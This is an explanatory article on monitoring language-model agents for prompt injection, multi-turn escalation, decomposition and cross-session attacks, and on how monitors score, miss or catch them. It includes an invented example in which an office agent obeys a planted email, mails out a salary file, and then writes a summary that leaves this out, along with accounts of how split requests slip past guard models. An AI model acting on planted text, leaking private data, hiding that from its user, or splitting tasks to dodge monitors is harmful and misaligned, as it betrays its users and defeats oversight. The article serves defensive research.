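# Monitoring language-model agents for multi-turn attacks and data leakage

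## How agents are attacked and what a monitor can see

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a mailbox, a file store or a web browser. Companies use agents to answer mail, write code and look things up. These agents often read text from strangers while holding private data, and attackers exploit that combination. Some attackers steer an agent into harmful work over a long conversation, and others plant instructions in something the agent will read, often to make it send data to people who have no right to it. A monitor is a separate system that reads the record of what an agent does and scores or blocks actions that look suspicious. Monitors read different parts of that record, so they can catch different attacks.

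### The agent loop and the data it exposes

At each step of the loop, the model reads its context, all the text gathered so far, and writes either a message or a tool call. After a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the context, and the model takes another step. The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) represents each entry of a trace as a sender, a receiver and some content. The senders include the user, the agent and every tool, and indirectly anyone whose email or web page a tool retrieves.

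In an invented example, an employee asks her company's office assistant to summarise the morning's mail (message 1). The agent calls the mail tool (2), which returns six emails (3). One is from a stranger and contains an instruction, disguised as part of a routine supplier review, to fetch the company's salary file and send it to an outside address. The agent opens the file (4), its contents join the context (5), the agent emails them to that address (6), and the mail tool confirms that the email was sent (7). The agent then writes the summary the employee asked for (8), which is accurate but doesn't mention the salary file.

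A model may act on a stranger's email because the user's request and the retrieved text end up in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command, looks similar. Developers fixed it by marking which part of a query is data, so that the database never executes that part. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category of "data" to enforce. OpenAI seems to agree, since Fortune (2025) quoted the company as calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

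Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. The office assistant has all three: the salary file, a mailbox that anyone can write to, and outgoing mail. If the assistant could not send anything outside, the stranger's email might still get it to open the file, but the contents would not get out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same structure in terms of a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

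The example is realistic. OpenAI describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 7 October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both AI assistants and human readers. It is much less clear how often such attempts succeed. Writing in SC Media, a practitioner at the security vendor Sophos cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026, but calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known cases are research demonstrations.

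### Who sends the harmful content, and how it spreads

In the office example the user is the victim of harmful text sent by a stranger, but in other attacks the user is the attacker. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, gave an early description of gradual escalation, which they named Crescendo. The user opens with a general question and then builds on the model's replies, moving in small steps towards something the model would have refused at the start. They reported high success rates against the chat systems of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, declines to compare such rates across studies because the studies use different target versions, turn limits and judges of success.

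Anyone reading the whole conversation can notice gradual escalation, but a decomposition attack may not escalate at all. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as splitting a harmful goal into sub-requests that together accomplish it, though none does alone. Suppose an employee may see department pay totals but not individual pay. The employee can work out a colleague's salary by requesting two totals, one that includes the colleague and one that doesn't, and each request looks like ordinary budgeting. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made the early, general argument that permissible outputs can combine into an impermissible one. They concluded that developers should treat the filtering of model outputs as a security problem, which better classifiers alone would not solve.

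OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, puts malicious instructions into the context. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users themselves trick a model into misbehaving, though many people confuse the two. The difference matters for monitoring because every message from the user is innocent during an injection, so a monitor that checks only the user's messages cannot detect the attack.

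Any of these attacks can also be spread over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes injections that arrive one fragment at a time, thefts in which the agent reads a secret in one session and sends it out in a later one, and "mosaic" attacks in which the attacker reconstructs sensitive information by asking hundreds of harmless questions. The pieces have to be stored somewhere between sessions, such as in the agent's long-term memory, a shared file, a database row or the attacker's own notes. For example, an email on Monday might lead an office's AI assistant to copy salary figures into a shared document, and in a new session on Thursday the assistant might email that document out as a status report.

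An attack can go unnoticed because the agent may still complete the user's task, so a completed task is not evidence that a run was safe. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) covers 1,890 runs in which attacks passed through files that an earlier session had left behind. In 53.0% of these runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal.

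How common such attacks are in deployment is unknown. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) shows that they work in the pipelines it studied, but its authors could not estimate prevalence without access to production logs. At least one campaign has been documented. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts how attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against some thirty victims by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, and how Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

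The more widely an attack is spread across turns and sessions, the more a monitor must read to recognise it. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 methods of multi-turn attack and matches them to the scope at which the harmful intent becomes visible: a single turn, a full session, or several linked sessions. A monitor needs the full session to recognise most escalation and decomposition within one conversation, and it needs to link sessions to recognise attacks split over isolated ones. For split attacks, the paper offers a structural argument and no experiments, but the argument is hard to dispute because a classifier cannot recognise a pattern in text it never receives.

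### Refusal, prevention and detection

Monitoring is one of several defences, and the model's own training usually takes effect first. In the office example, a well-trained model would read the stranger's email, ignore the instruction and write the summary. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail this way, but it gives no rate and can't count attacks it hasn't noticed.

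Preventive designs restrict what the agent can do, so that a misled model can do little damage. David C recommends deterministic safeguards of this kind over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training body. Their central recommendation is "default-deny" for tools, in which a policy engine checks each call and refuses any that no rule allows. A rule for the office assistant might forbid mail to outside addresses once a stranger's text has entered the context. The rule holds however persuasive the email is, but it also stops the employee from having the assistant answer a customer. Such drawbacks help explain why people still want monitors. SC Media reported that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL,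 a research design in which the model proposes actions and a policy engine outside it decides on them.

Detection means watching for attacks without changing the agent. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise it. Vendors advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. An attacker who can keep trying may find one of the 5% that get through, which is a good reason not to rely on a monitor alone. A monitor can still help, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and David C points out that the failed tool calls along the way can reveal them early.

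Prevention and detection sometimes overlap. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

### Three choices that define a monitor

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of the trace the monitor reads, which may be the latest message, everything so far, or only what users and tools have sent. The cadence is when the monitor judges, which may be at every message, only when the agent acts, or at selected moments. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), for example, uses a fixed rule to pick out pending actions, and a language model audits only those and can block them before they run.

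The scoring function turns what the monitor has read into a number. Pramod and colleagues mostly prompt a language model to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and, for models they run themselves, average five ratings. Guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy, supply a probability instead. The operator then sets a threshold $\theta$, and the monitor raises its first flag at message

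$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \geq \theta\},$$

where $C$ is the set of messages it judges and $\sigma_t$ is the score at message $t$. If no score reaches the threshold, there is no flag.

Four monitors with different views would find quite different things in the office trace.

- **Inputs.** This monitor reads the employee's request and the six emails. It has the earliest chance of all, at message 3, before the agent has done anything. But the planted text reads like business mail, and OpenAI warns that input filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Nor can this monitor tell whether the agent went on to obey.
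- **Actions.** This one reads the tool calls and compares them with the task. Opening a file at message 4 is odd but defensible, since a summary might need it. Mailing salaries to a stranger at message 6 has no place in summarising mail. A flag helps only inside the harm window, the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the attacker's goal, so the monitor has to judge message 6 before the mail tool runs.
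- **Outputs.** Here everything depends on what counts as an output. A monitor that reads outgoing mail finds names and salaries at message 6, though it still has to know whether the recipient is the company's payroll firm, a matter of what researchers call contextual integrity. A monitor that reads only replies to the user gets message 8, a blameless summary.
- **Whole sessions.** With all eight messages in view, a monitor can match the address in message 6 to the stranger's email in message 3 and find no trace of it in the employee's request. That is the best evidence available, and it costs the most reading. If the monitor runs only when the session ends, the file has gone. In the version that runs from Monday to Thursday, each session taken alone may look ordinary.

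### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers compare monitors by running them on cases they already know to be attacks or harmless. Suppose the company tests its action monitor on 100 sessions that contain an attack and 1,000 harmless ones, and scores each session by its highest-scoring message. These counts are invented.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False-positive rate |
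|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 97 | 150 | 97% | 15% |

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The rows differ only in the monitor's threshold, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate beside it. A company can tolerate only so much interruption to legitimate work, so Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of no more than 10%. These two rates don't determine precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, because precision also depends on how common attacks are.

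AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that the monitor scores a random attack above a random harmless case, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the points from the three rows above with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97. AUROC is useful for ranking monitors but poor for deciding whether to deploy one, because much of the area comes from false-positive rates that no company would accept.

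All of these measures depend on which runs the tester counts as harmless. For example, the agent may receive the stranger's email and ignore it. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 agent runs, separates such resisted attacks from successful attacks, ordinary runs and innocent content that only resembles an attack. Pramod and colleagues count resisted attacks as harmless, and in their injection tests the harmless class contains nothing else.

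That choice affects how to read the paper's most striking result. Two monitors received the same full history and used the same underlying model, Gemma 4. The one that rated the intent of the conversation's content reached an AUROC of 0.52 on prompt injection, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. The one that rated the agent's current action reached 0.985. Planted instructions were present in both classes, so a monitor could hardly tell them apart by content alone. The traces are also synthetic, and one model wrote all the completions. The comparison is still the right one for a company that wants to know whether its assistant has done harm, and it favours watching actions. But a company that wants to know whether someone is sending it attacks would count many of the first monitor's "false" alarms as correct.

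## Following intent across the turns of a conversation

If an employee works out a colleague's salary from two department totals, a monitor that scores one message at a time rightly gives each request a low score. It can also miss gradual escalation, because no single step looks large. To use earlier messages as evidence, researchers have tried having monitors reread the whole conversation, keep a running total of suspicion, use a classifier trained on complete conversations, or check rules about the order of events.

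### What single messages leave out

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how well decomposition hides an attack. They built 253 harmful tasks for agents, such as stealing data or falsifying audit logs, and had a language model split each one into about six subtasks. Three guard models, shown each subtask without the rest of the task, labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless. The figure is high partly because the researchers wanted subtasks that were harmless alone, and a guard model that passes a harmless request has made no mistake. The leading commercial agents' own training led them to refuse most of the whole tasks but very few of the subtasks. The subtasks were also easier to carry out, so the attacks often succeeded.

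A simple fix is to flag a conversation if any message in it is flagged, but this is only a limited improvement. A guard model that flags 3% of the pieces would flag at least one piece in about 17% of six-piece attacks, if its flags were independent. The rule also increases false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag about 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations.

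Averaging the scores also fails because, as *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) points out, a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. Ten mildly suspicious messages in a row therefore score no higher than one. The paper's method instead takes the highest score and raises it when risk persists or when several kinds of risk appear together. It reached 90.8% recall at a 1.20% false-positive rate on 10,654 conversations. However, the attacks came from a collection of adversarial prompts and the harmless conversations from real users' chats, so the result may partly reflect differences between the two sources.

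A fairer test of whether history helps changes only what the detector reads. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) gave one detector either the latest user message or all the user's messages so far. With the history, it missed 4.2% of attacks instead of 6.3%, and its false-positive rate fell from 51% to 22%. So most of the gain came from flagging fewer harmless conversations that had contained one odd message, though a 22% false-positive rate still makes the detector unusable for most companies.

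In their survey of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues found that success in controlled comparisons depended more on how deliberately an attacker organised the intent across turns than on longer context or extra attempts. A monitor that simply raises its risk score as a conversation gets longer is therefore tracking length instead of the more important factor, how the intent is organised.

### Rereading the growing conversation

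The most direct way to follow intent across turns is to show a language model the whole conversation after every message and ask whether it serves a harmful goal. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed this design, the prompted sequential monitor, in June 2025. The monitor estimates the probability that the goal is harmful and halts the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold the operator has tuned on separate data. It succeeds only if it halts harmful conversations at or before the harmful turn and lets harmless ones continue.

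Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues built DecomposedHarm to test the idea. Pramod and colleagues describe it as a dataset of harmful agent tasks, adapted from an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, and broken into sequences of harmless-looking subtasks, which people then checked. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that the monitor had a defence success rate of 93% on the dataset. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also mixed random harmless requests in among the subtasks. This made the harmful goal harder to recognise, as one would expect, since the relevant requests were then further apart and made up less of what the monitor read.

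A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 34,816 tokens over a conversation of 16 messages with 256 tokens each. That is 8.5 times the 4,096 tokens the conversation contains, and the multiple grows as the conversation gets longer. This gives operators a strong reason to use a small model as the monitor or to have it judge less often.

Scoring also depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. *TRACE* (2026) includes a rubric with which a language model scores a turn from the pattern of the whole conversation, with 5 as the most serious score. The model must not raise a score merely because the topic is sensitive, or lower it because the user claims an academic or fictional purpose. The score is at least 3 once the turns together show a harmful direction that no single turn would suggest, even if answering the current message would do no harm. It rises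 to 4 only if a natural, helpful answer would itself contain materially harmful content. The employee's second pay total would probably score 3, because the total is harmless on its own. With a threshold of 4, the operator would then let through the answer that completes the attack.

Even a capable model can miss many attacks when it reads the whole conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) tested several general-purpose models as detectors on 14,038 conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship Opus model, caught 78.3% of the attacks with a 5.8% false-positive rate, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 caught 59.1%. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, caught 36.2% when it saw only the last four turns. It caught 47.1% when it checked the full conversation separately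 for the user's intent, the potential harm and known tactics, and flagged the conversation if any one check was positive. The researchers worked for Zscaler, a security vendor, and were promoting their own detector, but the gap between models is large enough to matter even if the exact figures are off.

There is also some evidence that a monitor needs to keep a running tally of suspicion. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a coding agent spread a covert side task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

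### Adding up suspicion

The standard way to keep such a tally is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. The monitor gives each message a score $s_t$ and updates a running sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

It raises an alarm when the sum $S_t$ exceeds a level $h$. The allowance $k$ is roughly the highest score that an ordinary message should get. Scores above $k$ increase the sum, and scores below $k$ reduce it. The sum never falls below zero, so a long harmless opening cannot offset suspicious messages that come later.

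Suppose a monitor scores messages from 1 to 10, with $k = 3$ and $h = 5$. The scores below are invented.

| Message | Rising series: score | Rising series: sum | Low series: score | Low series: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The rising series triggers an alarm at message 6, although no message scores above 6 and a monitor that flagged only single messages scoring 7 or more would have missed it. CUSUM can also avoid raising an alarm over one high-scoring message. Scores of 2, 8, 2 and 1 give sums of 0, 5, 4 and 2, which trigger no alarm, whereas the single-message threshold would have flagged the 8.

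The sum for the low series stays at zero, which is correct if the conversation is ordinary. If it is a decomposition attack, CUSUM misses it, and a longer conversation would not help, because a score at or below $k$ never raises the sum. If the operator lowered $k$ to 1, the sums would be 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and the alarm would trigger at message 5, but it would also trigger on every harmless conversation with the same scores.

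The theory of CUSUM makes the same condition explicit. In its classical form, each increment is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the observed score during an attack divided by its probability in harmless conversation. Pratap and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Lorden's, CUSUM is asymptotically the best rule for limiting the worst-case delay at a given rate of false alarms if the increments average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. The theorem does not apply if attack messages score like harmless ones.

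Most of the design effort therefore goes into the scorer. *THRD* (2026) has a language model rate each turn from 1 to 5 before a separate step combines the ratings with the history. The prompt went through several revisions to keep the ratings calibrated. One revision required the model to write out both a harmless and a harmful reading of the request, and to choose the lower score unless the structure of the request gave concrete support for the harmful reading. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) scores content and also tracks how far the conversation has drifted in meaning, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is becoming more compliant. The measure of accumulated information is the most relevant to the salary example, where individually harmless answers are harmful in combination. The paper's check on real users' chats had only 59 conversations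 per class, a sample it describes as too small to support reliable statistics.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, trained a scorer instead of prompting one. Their system feeds the conversation so far through an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and converts the model's internal state into a risk score. CUSUM then adds up the scores, using the average for harmless conversations as $k$. When the sum nears the alarm level, a small additional model simulates eight attacking and eight harmless continuations of three turns each, and a large gap between the two sets triggers an early alarm. On three benchmarks, the system had an AUROC of about 0.91 and false-positive rates between 6.6% and 8.0%. They matched harmless conversations to attacks by topic, so the scorer could not succeed just by recognising dangerous subjects.

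A cumulative score across turns doesn't always help. *HRGuard* (2026), a system for detecting relationship manipulation, triggered about as often when it scored each turn separately as when it used a cumulative score or both. With most of the models tested, it intervened mainly at the second turn, and a cumulative score adds little when the risk is already clear by then.

### Learning from whole conversations

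Hu and colleagues built a detector that learns from labelled examples which relations between messages matter, so nobody has to choose $k$ or write a rubric. It works in two stages to avoid the computation needed to process the conversation as one long text.

In the first stage, a pre-trained language encoder reads each message separately, up to 256 tokens, and produces a summary vector for the message and a vector for each token. In the second stage, a small transformer receives the summaries, each marked with its position and speaker, and compares every summary with all the others. This lets it represent patterns such as a return to a subject the model has refused. It can also use the individual token vectors when the wording matters. The output is the probability that the conversation is an attack.

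Encoding each message separately saves a lot of computation because, in a standard transformer, every token in a text interacts with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, encoding them as one long text requires about 37.7 million interactions per layer, while encoding them separately requires about 1.6 million. The second stage adds comparatively few because it processes only 25 vectors.

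Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on the 14,038 mentioned above, of which 5,856 were attacks. The detector reached 92.1% recall, 95.9% precision and a 2.8% false-positive rate. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.9394, compared with 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The most informative experiment replaced the second stage with an average of the message vectors. Recall dropped to 75.6%, and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%. Both versions used the same encoder, so the loss came from ignoring how the messages relate. Comparing the summaries without looking back at the tokens preserved most of the recall (90.8%) but raised the false-positive rate to 5.1%, because some harmless instructional conversations have the same overall shape as an escalation.

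The lead over Claude is harder to interpret. The training and test sets draw harmless conversations from the same four public collections and share several types of attack. Even after careful removal of duplicates, the detector had learned from material similar to the test set, while the general-purpose models had not. The headline figures also measure verdicts on complete conversations, minus the assistant's final reply, so an operator can't use them to work out at which message the detector would have raised an alarm. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 turns, although some test conversations ran to 102.

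### Checking the order of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines which sequences of events count as a violation, whereas a trained classifier gives only a probability, without reasons. SpecGuard turns each exchange, meaning a user message and the reply to it, into a set of fifteen yes-or-no facts. Six concern the user, such as whether the message has a harmful objective or asks the model to continue earlier work. Seven concern the reply, such as whether it contains procedural detail or is an effective refusal. The other two summarise the conversation history.

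No language model decides these facts. Fixed text patterns find evidence in the messages, and further checks decide whether the evidence counts. A request to continue, for example, only links to an earlier objective if that objective belongs to the same category of risk and is still active. Ten rules then operate on the facts. Four look within a single exchange and six across two consecutive ones. One of the six, somewhat abbreviated, is

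$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful objective} \;\land\; \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \;\land\; \text{substantive help})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some exchange" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next exchange". "Substantive help" requires specific content and no effective refusal.

The software checks this rule with a three-state machine. It starts in a searching state and moves to a waiting state when a user pursues a harmful objective. If the next exchange contains both a request to continue and substantive help, it moves to the alarm state and stays there. Otherwise, it keeps waiting if the user has pursued a harmful objective again and goes back to searching if not. Every alarm comes with the rule, the exchanges and the passages of text that triggered it, so a reviewer can check the reasoning.

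| Dataset | Conversations | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught only with the cross-exchange rules | False alarms those rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 184 | 5 |

The researchers finalized SpecGuard's rules before the evaluation and used the same ones on all three datasets. They compared SpecGuard with four guard models, the best of which caught 63%, 49% and 58% of the attacks. But they showed the guard models only one exchange at a time, so the comparison can't separate the value of conversation history from the value of SpecGuard's rules.

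The last two columns of the table are the better guide to what ordering contributes, because only the rules differ between them. The cross-exchange rules add many detections and few false alarms. Yet without them SpecGuard would still have caught about 97%, 88% and 80% of the attacks. The four remaining rules do have some access to history, because some of the facts carry information forward from earlier exchanges. Even so, most attacks in these benchmarks seem to be detectable within one exchange if the monitor reads both the request and the reply.

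SpecGuard would probably miss cases like the employee who asks for two pay totals, because both of the rules that the paper explains in detail require a user message that pursues a harmful objective, and the employee never sends one. Every rule also requires a reply with substantive content, so SpecGuard cannot raise an alarm before the model has written something harmful. It can still prevent harm in live use, because the software holds each reply until the rules clear it. Checking took an average of about 14 milliseconds per exchange in a batch run on an ordinary processor.

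### Why one audit found so little

An audit that Pratap and colleagues published in August 2026 contrasts with these results. They ran four-turn decomposition attacks against six open models, with 1,000 conversations per model, and used a CUSUM monitor to flag conversations. Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 306 of those, a recall of 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, or 15.1%. Flagging 15.1% of all conversations at random would have caught more jailbreaks.

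The summing rule can't be the main cause, because SafeDream also uses CUSUM and performs well. The scores being summed are a more likely cause. SafeDream's scorer was trained on multi-turn attacks and tested on conversations from the same benchmarks. In the audit, a keyword scorer handled half the conversations and a language model handled the other half, and the paper reports only their combined result. Keywords are nearly useless against polite, paraphrased requests, so the combined figure may understate how well the language model did. But if the jailbreaks were evenly divided, the language model caught at most about 24% of its half, and that assumes the keyword scorer caught none.

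The paper is also unclear about how much of the conversation the scorers received. It describes the monitor as inspecting the cumulative conversation after each turn, but attributes the failure to the scores of individual turns, which stayed in the harmless range. If the scorers received only the latest turn, the audit confirms that messages are misleading when scored alone. The result is more worrying if they received the whole conversation, because then scoring the full history failed too.

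The attacks differed too. Pratap and colleagues compare their 12.11% with the 93% reported on DecomposedHarm and suggest that the subtasks in that dataset looked more suspicious individually. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They had also chosen CUSUM themselves, because the original design does not specify how to accumulate evidence. Other high scores also come from easier material. In the training data that Hu and colleagues describe, decomposition accounts for only 2,095 of 48,339 attacks, while about half wrap a harmful request in a respectable pretext, which leaves the request somewhere in the text for a classifier to find.

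The short length of the audit's conversations probably made things worse. They ended after four turns, and a running sum needs time to grow. In the worked example above, the alarm came at message 6. Conversations in SafeMTData, one of the benchmarks on which SafeDream did well, average about 8.7 turns.

The audit behind the 15.1% false-positive rate counts every conversation that did not end in a jailbreak as clean, but it appears to have run attacks throughout. Many of the 523 "false" alarms may therefore have been correct detections of attacks that the model resisted, and the rate doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt a company's ordinary users. Even if those attempts are counted as attacks, the monitor still performs poorly, since it flagged only 13.8% of all 6,000 conversations.

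We can't tell how much each difference contributed because they all changed at once. Running SafeDream's scorer on the audit's conversations would largely separate the scorer's effect from that of the attacks, but neither paper does this. My reading of the evidence is not a sound basis for a deployment. A company's own test, using attacks whose individual messages are innocuous, would be a much better basis than either 12% or 93%.

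### How early an attack shows

A monitor that recognises an attack only at the last message may not stop it in time, so several groups have tested detectors on the opening turns alone. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks, the escalating kind described earlier, and represented each conversation as a path through a space where texts with similar content lie close together. They tried to predict from the path's shape whether the attack would succeed.

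The researchers' first result, an AUROC of 0.99, was almost entirely an artefact of conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always ran to the limit of eight turns, so the classifier had in effect learned to count turns. When the researchers kept only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. The guard model Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on six turns and was at chance on four. Any study whose attacks and harmless conversations differ in length risks the same problem.

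These figures describe a narrower task than early detection. Every conversation in the dataset was an attack, so the classifier separated attacks that would succeed from those that would fail, and the figures don't measure how many harmless conversations it would flag. Restricting the data to conversations of at least six turns also removed the attacks that succeeded fastest, which an early warning would most need to catch.

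*Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026) included harmless conversations as well as deceptive ones. From the first three turns, its detector reached a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.64 on test data, so more than a third of its alarms were false. The paper also reports 80% accuracy on the deceptive conversations, which is hard to reconcile with that recall. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined the internal states of the models under attack. These states separated harmful from harmless conversations only weakly in the early turns and much better in the middle and late ones. The paper suggests that later messages may state the harmful intent more openly.

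SafeDream's alarms came on average between 1.06 and 1.20 turns before the model complied, while the guard models that judged each turn separately raised theirs slightly after it. One turn of warning is enough to withhold the harmful reply, but it is far from recognising an attack at the start. For the opening turns, Ozmen and Majumdar propose using the score to adjust how strict a content filter is as the conversation continues. This suits such a weak signal better than blocking does, because an early false alarm then leads to some extra checking instead of ending the user's conversation.

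## Judging the agent's actions against its task

It is hard to tell from the opening turns of a conversation where it is heading, and a planted email can read like ordinary business. But an attacker who wants salary data still needs the agent to fetch it and send it somewhere, so several research groups have built monitors that focus on the agent's actions. Some compare each tool call with the user's request, and others look for runs that differ from normal work. Results from an Oxford benchmark suggest that monitoring actions works for both prompt injection and decomposition attacks, although the monitors are much better at recognising an attack than at finding the point where it turns harmful.

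### Why harm shows in tool calls

In the office example, the stranger's email does damage only if the agent opens the salary file and uses the mail tool to send it out of the company. The surrounding software records both actions. Pramod and colleagues extend this argument to decomposition attacks, where the user's messages may add up to a harmful goal but only the agent can carry it out. They therefore say harm starts in the agent's messages, whoever the attacker is.

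A tool call is also specific enough to compare with the agent's task. The call at message 6 specifies a tool, a recipient and an attachment, and a monitor can check whether the task requires each of them.

Some attacks never produce a tool call that looks wrong. A forged invoice can change an account number, so the agent makes the payment the user asked for but sends it to the wrong person. Planted text can get the agent to put a fraudulent link in its answer, which involves no tool. Other attacks only try to stop the agent from finishing its work. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read during everyday tasks. Of the 2,294 successful attacks in their sample, 101 aimed only to block the user's task.

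### Asking whether an action serves the user

AlignmentCheck prompts a language model to compare an agent's actions with its task. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced it in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) as part of Meta's open-source defences for agents. Meta uses the LlamaFirewall framework in production, but the researchers describe AlignmentCheck as experimental.

After each step, the monitor receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and its latest action. It is prompted to judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran the released prompt on recorded traces, where each action consisted of a tool name and its arguments, without the tool's output. If the monitor answers yes for any step, it flags the whole trace. False alarms therefore become more likely as the run gets longer, as they do when one flagged message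 is enough to flag a conversation.

In the office example, the monitor would receive the employee's request and then each tool call in turn. It should flag message 6 even though it does not receive the stranger's email.

Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical scenario rather than an experiment. A travel-planning agent reads a review site containing planted instructions. A small classifier, PromptGuard 2, first scans the page for common attack wording. If it misses the instructions and the agent starts summarising the user's private chat history, AlignmentCheck should flag this as unrelated to planning a trip and stop the run before any data leaks.

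Withholding the tool outputs from the monitor has two advantages. The attacker cannot address the monitor directly through the planted text, and the monitor cannot raise an alarm merely because an attack is present, so it has to find evidence that the agent obeyed. The monitor loses some of this protection if the agent copies the attacker's words into the arguments of a tool call, which the monitor does read.

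The drawback is that tool outputs often explain legitimate actions. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the bill in her landlord's email, the account number appears only in the email, so AlignmentCheck cannot check whether the account belongs to the landlord. It would also have trouble with a malicious user, because every action in a decomposition attack serves a request that the user made.

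Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck, running on an open model, usually ranked successful attacks above harmless AgentDojo runs (AUROC 0.930), but most of its alerts would be false if only 2% of sessions were attacks.

### Tracing an action back to the text behind it

Another way to judge an action is to find out what prompted it. MELON, a defence that Pramod and colleagues describe, runs each step again with the user's task hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the task probably didn't prompt it. This method requires access to the live agent, because a recorded trace cannot show what the agent would have done without the task.

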